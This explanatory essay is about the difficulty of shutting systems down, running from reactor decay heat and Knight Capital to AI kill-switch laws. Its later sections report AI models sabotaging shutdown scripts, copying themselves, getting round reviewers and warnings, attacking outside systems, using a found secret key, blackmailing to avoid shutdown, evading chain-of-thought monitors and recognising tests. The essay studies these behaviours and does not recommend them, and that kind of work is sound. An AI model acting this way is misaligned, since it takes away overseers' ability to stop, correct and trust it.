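A nuclear reactor has an excellent emergency stop. The control rods go in within a few seconds and end the chain reaction. But the fragments of the atoms that have already split are radioactive, and they continue to give off heat that no switch can turn off. An approximation by the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives this decay heat as

*P* = 0.066 × *P*₀ × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2)

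where *P*₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *T* is the number of seconds it ran beforehand. For a reactor of 3,000 megawatts thermal that has run for a year, *T* is about 31.5 million, and the results are:

- One second after shutdown: 0.066 × 3,000 × (1 − 0.032) = 192 megawatts
- One hour after: 0.066 × 3,000 × (0.194 − 0.032) = 32 megawatts
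- One day after: 0.066 × 3,000 × (0.103 − 0.032) = 14 megawatts

A day after shutdown, the reactor's heat output has fallen by more than 99%, but the remaining 14 megawatts is enough to heat and boil away about 20 tonnes of cold water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts.

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power, so diesel generators started up to run the cooling pumps. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators and many of the batteries. Over the next few days all three cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

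Reactor 1 had a condenser that could cool it without pumps. Its designers had made the condenser's valves close automatically if the control power failed, so that radioactive steam could not escape through a broken pipe. When the tsunami cut off the power, this feature largely shut off the reactor's only remaining cooling, and for hours the staff believed the condenser was still working.

Software can also be unsafe to stop halfway. If an AI agent is moving a customer database to a new server, a sudden stop may leave some records in neither place. Database engineers deal with this by grouping steps into a transaction, in which either all of the changes take effect or none do, so the program can stop at any moment. Payments and emails are harder to undo once the recipient has them.

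### Speed

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. According to the American securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight installed new software for SMARS in late July 2012, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software marked orders with the same marker that had once switched on Power Peg.

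Power Peg split a customer's order into small pieces and sent them out until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore sent out pieces without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, $3.5 billion of it in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost over $460 million getting rid of these positions.

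Knight's staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell which source was responsible. They tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so marked orders now triggered it there as well.

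Staff could have quickly put SMARS into a safe state by disconnecting it. This would have stopped new orders, although the firm would still have had to deal with the trades already made. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the program almost immediately.

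Before the market opened, another program had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### Dependence

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 pm until 8:15 pm Eastern time. Its communications network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA could keep other planes on the ground, but about 3,500 were already in the air, and their pilots needed the failing radio and radar services until they could land.

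Switching off the whole network would have cut off the radio frequencies that still worked. Controllers used those frequencies and the remaining radar to land the aircraft safely. Meanwhile, technicians blocked traffic from the two sites in Texas and Arkansas that seemed to be causing the trouble, and disabled one function on about 60 similar routers.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, later told Congress that a contractor's technician in Arkansas had forced through a router installation without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. This sent a flood of signals into the network over a backup copper line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* reported that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.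 On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation.

Restarting took longer than the stop because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled more than 4,000 flights the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands of US flights cancelled, delayed as air travel system recovers*. Travel Noire (2026) put the total at over 18,000 in three days, with more than 1.5 million passengers affected.

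An electricity grid that has lost all power is even harder to restart, because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Grid operators begin with a few black-start stations, which can start without power from the grid, such as hydroelectric plants with their own small generators. They use power from these to start a larger station, then reconnect customers a few at a time and eventually join the restored areas together. A North American rule of thumb is that each new group of customers should use no more than 5% of the generating capacity already running, so with 200 megawatts running, operators would add at most 10 megawatts at a time. A larger jump in demand could slow the generators so much that their protection systems disconnect them, and operators would have to start again.

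The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds at 12:33 pm Spanish time on 28 April 2025. Their operators could draw on hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco, but Spain did not restore its whole transmission network until about 4 am the next day. A grid operator that suspected its automated controller of misbehaving would have to weigh such a delay against the damage the controller might do. FirstEnergy's operators faced a smaller version of this choice in 2003, when they considered restarting their computers.

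### Copies on many machines

The WannaCry worm spread around the world on 12 May 2017, locking people's files and demanding payment. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to study the worm, accidentally triggering this kill switch and stopping most new infections within hours. This did not unlock any files, and attackers could remove the check from later versions.

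Without such a switch, somebody has to clean every machine, as with Conficker. Suppose that a program has infected a million computers and that each day owners clean 10% of those still infected. If the program infects no new machines, removing the last copy takes more than four months. If each copy also infects one new machine every ten days, the number of infected computers hardly falls.

Removal is much faster when all the copies take instructions from the same place. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of more than a million infected computers. They used the servers to send an update that removed the malware in April. But a program that resisted removal could stop accepting such updates, or its author could make it do so.

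*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) points out that AI companies run their models on many servers at once, so there is no single plug to pull. A company can still stop all the servers if it controls them. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs, so the agent cannot use a company's systems even if it is still running somewhere. According to Salesforce, the block works even if the agent tries to evade it. But credentials issued by somebody else would remain valid.

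Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it has much less control over the model and cannot recall copies on other people's computers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with a valid licence. A chip would stop working if nobody renewed its licence, as with a dead-man switch. The scheme would require cooperation from every country that can make advanced chips, and it would not affect chips already in use.

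Dormant copies of an AI system might also survive a shutdown on scattered devices and start up again when people restore the network. For this reason, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a hostile AI system from removing the threat. No AI system is known to have survived a shutdown this way on a large scale, but human attackers posed a similar problem at the Polish heating plant in December 2025, when staff restored their controllers while the attackers were still in the network.

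### Doubt and reluctance

On 6 July 1988 an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, in a disaster that killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept sending oil into the shared pipeline after their managers knew about the fire. This kept the pressure up and fed the fire. The managers could see the flames and had the means to stop production, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that they were reluctant to take responsibility for doing so.

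This reluctance comes partly from who is blamed for a mistake. Suppose that stopping a plant costs $2 million, and that a disaster would cost $200 million. Stopping is worth it on average if the chance of disaster is above 2 ÷ 200 = 1%. But if a manager stops the plant every time the chance is just above 1%, about 99 stops in 100 will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager whose bosses complain about every unnecessary stop will probably wait until the danger is much clearer.

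The people in charge may also not know which machine to stop. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials most needed to know who or what was behind the attack. If they guessed wrong, they might shut down an American company's agents while a foreign government continued its attack, or make a dangerous accusation against a foreign government when the cause was a runaway program.

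Clear authority can reduce the delay. In the 2026 ground stop, Duffy told his team to do whatever was necessary if they were not completely sure that flying was safe, according to Bedford's testimony in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The team could halt departures without first finding the faulty router.

OpenAI adopted a similar presumption after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They therefore don't have to prove danger before acting. Thirty minutes may still be too long, since Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time. OpenAI says it aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

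The rule also works only if the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the result does not show what share of ordinary misbehaviour the monitoring would miss.

### Stand-down drills

Companies can test in advance whether they can shut down their AI agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. It also recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass such a drill.

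An agent's harness is the software that connects its model to its tools and accounts. A model may reply that it has stopped while a task it scheduled earlier is still running, so a thorough drill would check the harness as well as the reply. The testers could stop a group of agents partway through a shared job, check whether each agent's credentials still work, look for scheduled tasks and measure how long everything took. The article stresses testing agents in groups because about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they were meant to work separately.

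These drills are so far a recommendation to organisations that buy agents, particularly for defence and critical infrastructure. The main objection is that an agent may obey in a drill but not in a real emergency, particularly if it can tell the two apart. This objection applies less to drills that cut off access without the agent's cooperation, though they can still miss a means of access that the testers did not know about.

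### Rules for banks and high-risk AI

The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance for financial firms lists a kill switch as one way to stop a model. The bank released the draft for public consultation on 24 June 2026, and the Hindustan Times still described it as a draft in November. The newspaper also reported that several American banks were reviewing how to stop their own agents. But a bank that switches off its fraud-screening model has to let payments through unchecked, hold them all up or find enough people to check them. A kill switch is therefore of limited use without a manual procedure or an older model to take over.

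Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act is in force, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

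Article 14 does more than require an off switch, which is an improvement, because it also mentions a safe state and warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much. But the law cannot create a safe state where none exists, as with an aircraft in flight, and a person with this bias may not press the button. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test.

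### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down completely. It would apply to models developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a model in the previous year. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 November the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the congressional term ended in early January.

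Under the bill, the government would have to rely on companies to restrict or shut down their own models, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act. The company might begin by slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an older version. If it defied an order, it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a company that earned $50 billion a year from its model, or $137 million a day, the penalty might cost less than obeying, although the government could also take the company to court.

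Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that a clever model could resist being shut down, for example by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. A law requiring companies to have a switch cannot guarantee that it will work against such a model. The objection would be weaker if companies followed the engineers' rule of cutting off power and credentials from somewhere the model can't reach.

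More immediately, the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the model that OpenAI was testing had not been released to the public. The exclusion makes sense when researchers ask a model to attack an imitation company on an isolated network, but less so once the model has left the test and attacked a real company. The bill's wording leaves room for argument about whether the exclusion would still apply in that case.

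### Misused and mistaken shutdowns

A kill switch can do harm even when it works as intended. At the smaller Polish heating plant, the attackers caused their damage by stopping the controllers. An intruder who gained control of the kill switch for a widely used AI model could similarly disrupt every hospital, bank and factory that relied on the model. The switch therefore needs to be as well protected as the system it controls, but its legitimate users must still be able to reach it quickly in an emergency.

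Bad data can also trigger automatic stops. In March 2008, an engineer updated the software on an office computer connected to the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The update reset some of the plant's data, and the safety system registered the missing data as a shortage of cooling water and shut down a reactor for 48 hours. Nobody was hurt, and other power stations made up for the lost electricity. A mistaken shutdown of an AI model would be similarly harmless only if its users had an alternative.

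Governments might also misuse a kill switch to silence a model that criticised them or to hurt a company they disliked. The American bill reduces this risk by requiring a report to Congress and allowing the company to appeal to the secretary. But the order stays in force during the appeal, and if the secretary does not reply within five days, the appeal counts as refused. One ground for an order under the bill is that a model pursued any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a customer-service agent that gave out discounts against company policy.

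The bill requires the secretary to consider the disruption of critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and any order must be proportionate to the danger. These protections are sensible, but they leave a lot to one official's judgement. Requiring more approvals would reduce the risk of misuse but slow the response to a real emergency.

### Large-scale measures against a rogue AI

If no company could stop a dangerous AI system, a government might try to destroy the computers and networks it used. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to do this. He assumed the system had spread around the world and threatened people or the survival of the US government.

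His most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting pulse can produce an electric field of 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, which may destroy small electronic components. But a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field about tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering just a tenth of it would take

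(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The pulses could also destroy the power grids that people need to survive, while well-protected copies of the AI might keep running. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, either by interfering with the systems that route traffic and translate domain names into addresses or by physically disconnecting equipment. This might keep copies of the AI from coordinating or spreading. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even a partial one would disrupt food deliveries, payments and hospitals. His third option is a specialised AI that would hunt down the rogue one. It would do less damage if it worked, but nobody has built one, and its operators could lose control of it too.

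Vermeer calls his research paper preliminary, and it is not an official plan. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and joint planning before a crisis. He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be useful much earlier. Gruetzemacher adds that governments can make drastic measures less harmful by preparing in advance, such as by securing food and medicine supplies. Officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be bearable.

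### Which obstacles can design remove?

The obstacles call for different remedies:

| Obstacle | Kind | What design can do |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate safe state | Physical | Allow more time, but not abolish the underlying process |
| Speed | Physical limit on people | Stop the machine automatically when it exceeds a known limit |
| Dependence | Physical and organisational | Provide backups and a tested way to restart |
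| Copies on many machines | Technical and organisational | Keep all copies under one operator's control; this is no help with copies already released |
| Doubt and reluctance | Organisational | Make stopping the default and show clearly what has failed |

No design can stop decay heat, but some newer reactors, such as the Westinghouse AP1000, store enough water above the reactor to cool it for 72 hours without outside power or operator action. That is much longer than the staff at Fukushima had. Similarly, planes will always have to land before anyone can switch them off, but air traffic controllers can have a second radio network that shares no equipment with the first.

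Organisations can remove more of the other obstacles, often cheaply. Knight needed to link an existing limit to its trading program and give somebody permission to disconnect the program. The managers of the platforms near Piper Alpha needed to know that nobody would punish them for stopping production. Such rules tend to weaken after years without an emergency, because the losses from an unnecessary stop are easier to see than the disaster that a necessary one prevented.

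Computers running an AI model are physically among the easiest machines to stop. They need no cooling once the power is off, and an unfinished calculation hurts no one. Stopping them becomes hard when operators connect the model to a process that cannot pause, give it access to machines they do not control, or dismiss the people who could do its work by hand. Operators make these decisions before anything goes wrong, so they can test the consequences by switching the model off for a day and seeing whether the work continues.

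## Experiments on AI models: shutdown, self-copying and unauthorised action

Operators can cut the power to a model's servers without its cooperation, but many ordinary commands to stop pass through files and programs that an AI agent can change. Researchers call it shutdown resistance when a system prevents or delays its own shutdown, whether or not it has any motive to survive. Since 2025, several groups have tested how often models do this, whether they could copy themselves to other machines, and how often they exceed their authority.

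### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a set of arithmetic problems on an isolated computer. A model had to enter a command to receive each problem. Partway through, a message warned it that the next command would shut the machine down, leaving the set unfinished. The shutdown program was a file that the model could tamper with, and Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model tampered with the file and carried on with the problems.

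In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though its instructions told it to allow one. The full study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered 13 models, with about 1,000 runs for each model and wording. The rates that Thorstad reports from it depend heavily on the instructions:

- With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.
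- When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and Grok 4 in 72%.
- When the message made clear that they should allow it even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs.
- When the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

A 2 per cent failure rate is harmless in an arithmetic exercise, but at that rate an operator who sent 1,000 shutdown orders would expect about 20 to fail.

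### Were the instructions ambiguous?

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that the models had been given two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each wording. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately entered the command that would shut it down, so even submitting its answers early counted as a failure.

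Gemini complied in 7% of runs without any instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user had told it in advance to comply. In the remaining 16%, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told it that shutdown came before everything else, and that it should keep entering the command, because in some runs it had stopped, apparently taking this to be the way to comply. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

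A model that shows no resistance in a test may still resist occasionally. If it resisted in 0.3% of cases, there would be about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs, so a test of that size can rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that they too thought the models were mainly trying to finish the task. They pointed out that some of the models they tested still resisted shutdown when instructed to give it absolute priority. They also thought that finding a wording that stops the resistance proves little, because someone who searches long enough can probably find instructions that remove or produce almost any behaviour. For the same reason, readers need to know how hard an experimenter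 searched before finding a disturbing result, and Palisade found this one on roughly its second attempt.

An independent researcher repeated the test in December 2025, in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The difference could be chance, since the smaller sample is consistent with rates from 8% to 22% and Palisade's figure also has a margin of error. With DeepMind's wording, o4-mini never resisted in 100 runs.

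Thorstad doubts that we can infer much about catastrophe from the results. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept doing arithmetic, the study used a single task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance once the user told the models to allow shutdown. These are good reasons not to extrapolate far. But ambiguous instructions do not explain Grok 4's results very well, because it resisted in two-thirds of runs after the user had told it to accept shutdown even at the expense of the task.

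### Finishing the task or staying switched on

Training could produce shutdown resistance in two ways. Developers reward models for completing difficult tasks, so a model may learn to get round obstacles, including a shutdown program. It would then resist shutdown only because shutdown would stop it finishing the task, just as it would fix a missing file that was holding it up. Alternatively, training might give a model a general tendency to preserve itself, which would appear even when it had no task left to finish.

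Palisade's original test cannot show whether a model resisted shutdown to finish its task or to preserve itself, because the shutdown both stopped the task and switched off the model. An experimenter could vary these two effects independently. If the shutdown comes after the task is complete, a model that resists only to finish its task has no reason to resist, but one that resists to preserve itself still does. The same should be true if another system is certain to finish the work.

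When Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave the shutdown order after the models had submitted their answers, all three models complied every time under the original instructions. This is good evidence that the unfinished task caused the resistance. However, in the runs where Gemini faced deletion, it also had clear instructions to put shutdown first. Neither test combined a finished task, permanent deletion and no explicit order to comply, which would be the most informative case.

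Palisade later reported that models resisted shutdown more often when told that they would never run again. This seems to support self-preservation as the explanation, but a model might also infer that nobody would come back to complete the task. A convincing experiment would use many different tasks, fix the wordings in advance and report the results for every wording, including those that had no effect. It would also test models whose goals come from training rather than from the user's latest message, because a clear message can override the one that set the task but might not override a trained goal.

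Readers of the DeepMind article disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One argued that the models already reasoned in the way that makes shutdown dangerous, because staying on is useful for almost any task, and that the models only gave more weight to explicit instructions. Omohundro's chess robot reasons the same way. Nanda answered that a model with no general tendency to protect itself can still work out that being switched off would interrupt its current task, and that this was enough to explain the results.

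Either tendency could keep an agent from obeying an operator who tries to stop it halfway through a job. The difference matters more for the remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough to correct a habit of finishing tasks, as long as somebody foresees the situation and writes them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore regard these results as a warning about accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, and as weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own.

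### The comparison with ape language

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they taught sign language to apes. Herbert Terrace of Columbia University at first believed that his chimpanzee Nim was forming sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made, and he said so publicly in 1979.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared that research with studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly and strategically pursues aims that its developers do not share. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for such behaviour. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They warn that research on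 scheming could repeat these mistakes.

The shutdown dispute illustrates all three. A model's written reasoning can resemble a person's excuse for disobeying, so readers may infer that the model wants to live. One alarming transcript can attract more attention than hundreds of uneventful runs. Palisade and DeepMind also disagreed about what counts as resistance. If a model looked inside the shutdown program and then complied, DeepMind would count that as resistance but Palisade would not.

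Running the arithmetic test a thousand times gives a precise rate for that test, but the test is still one contrived situation, and nobody knows how to calculate from it what the same model would do in a power station. This criticism is less damaging to claims about behaviour alone, because Grok 4 prevented the shutdown whatever its reason for doing so.

### Can a model copy itself?

A model that resisted shutdown, either as a goal in itself or because shutdown would interfere with another task, would be much harder to stop if it could install copies of itself elsewhere. AISI's RepliBench tests break this ability into smaller tasks. The model has to obtain its weights, acquire money and computing power, install a working copy, and keep it running. In April 2025 the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task.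 It had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, the best success rate on its simplified self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* mentions that models were getting better at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, which had been a weak point only months earlier. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the abilities appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none of the models behaved harmfully or tried to replicate spontaneously.

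A model with a 60% success rate on separate tasks might succeed in replicating itself much less often. If replication took five successive stages and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would succeed in 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of attempts. It might do better by retrying failed stages, or worse if a mistake alerted somebody. AISI used imitation payment services and cloud providers where it could, and did not test the whole process. It argues that a model that fails these tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all still might not be able to.

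Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in China did test the complete self-copying process in December 2024. They reported that agents built on two openly available models started a separate, working copy of themselves in 50% of trials with one model and 90% with the other. But the weights were already on the computer, so the agents did not have to steal them, pay for a machine or get past any security. AISI's tests also did not require a model to take its weights from a developer's guarded servers, or to keep its copies running for months while real companies closed the copies' accounts and investigators looked for them.

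AI models have since become much better at breaking into guarded networks. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took over part of an imitation company's network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and some of the network's defences, and a configuration mistake made the starting position easier than intended. Because the models were following instructions, the test measured their ability to break in but not whether they would do so unasked.

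### How a self-copying model differs from a worm

The Slammer worm occupied 376 bytes, and its copies spread in seconds. A large AI model is harder to move. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, it takes up a terabyte, about 2.7 billion times as much as Slammer. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds

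or about 22 hours. The connections inside a data centre are much faster, so size is less of an obstacle there.

The copy also needs a suitable machine. Conficker ran on millions of ordinary Windows computers, but running a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed takes something like a server with eight specialised chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory. Such servers are expensive and use about as much electricity as several houses, so their owners have good reason to notice one doing unexplained work. The long transfer of a terabyte may also attract attention before the copy starts.

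A copy might still go undetected in a data centre where many customers run AI models, as long as someone paid the bill. A model could also use a smaller model as its copy. One with 8 billion parameters could run on a good home computer, but it would be less capable and so less likely to manage the rest of the process. This trade-off will become less severe as small models improve.

### Rates of unauthorised action

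Self-copying would be an extreme case of a model acting without authority. Lesser cases are easier to measure, and developers publish results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in several situations. In one, an automatic reviewer had just refused permission for an action. In another, the model met a warning such as a denial of access. In a third, the model faced extremely difficult security exercises alongside a decoy system that was outside the task but held the answer.

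OpenAI also placed the models in simulated workplaces, with email and sales software, where careless actions could leak data or spend money. It then replayed in simulation 54,218 real programming tasks from its employees' work, and used another model to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or turning off monitoring. AISI tested both models separately in simulated security exercises that seemed to have been connected to the internet by accident.

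| Unauthorised behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round the automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in an imitation workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in replayed programming tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an attack on outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

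Astra exceeded its authority much less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but more often in AISI's. The last row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Ability may explain part of the reversal, because a weaker model may start an attack and fail to complete it. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra engaged in more unauthorised attack activity generally. The absence of attacks on OpenAI's decoy did not mean that Astra would leave outside systems alone in a different exercise.

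These rates also reflect difficult conditions, because OpenAI and AISI turned off safeguards that normally block such behaviour, and many of the tests were built to provoke it. OpenAI's default rules on when an agent should ask for confirmation reduced the rate of harm in the imitation workplaces from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

Clear limits also greatly reduced attacks on outside targets in AISI's exercises. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that Help Net Security reported for the same kind of exercise, which is another reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of the model.

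Astra often asked for permission, which Sol never did. Astra received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that a person probably had not written the message. Asking for permission was therefore a safeguard only if a person was there to refuse.

The replayed programming tasks are probably the best guide to how the models behave in ordinary use. They produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra found another service's secret key and used it to read messages without asking. None of the flags indicated that the model was pursuing a broader plan against its users. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, so a company that uses agents widely would have to deal with them regularly.

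Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain improper access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored within the company. These were attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. The rate cannot be compared with OpenAI's higher figure, because one job may involve many completions and the companies did not look for exactly the same things. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". The company explained in its August 2026 risk report that incidents in security evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave.

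Monitoring can also miss misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Astra included less incriminating information in that text than earlier models did, and it could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

### When a model recognises the test

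A model that recognises tests could make misbehaviour look rarer than it is, just as drivers who slow down for a speed camera make speeding look rarer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate will be 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

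Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the DeepMind shutdown test, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the failures where it had been told in advance to comply, the figure was 89%. A model that thinks the puzzle is to get past a shutdown program may do so even if it would not be willing to resist a real shutdown by its operators.

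Anthropic found the opposite effect in a 2025 experiment. Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model often threatened to expose him. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This is only a correlation, since the experimenters did not control which conclusion the model reached, but it suggests that tests can miss bad behaviour as well as provoke it.

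The reasoning of newer models refers to tests more often. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra had fewer flags only because it recognised the tests, although a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

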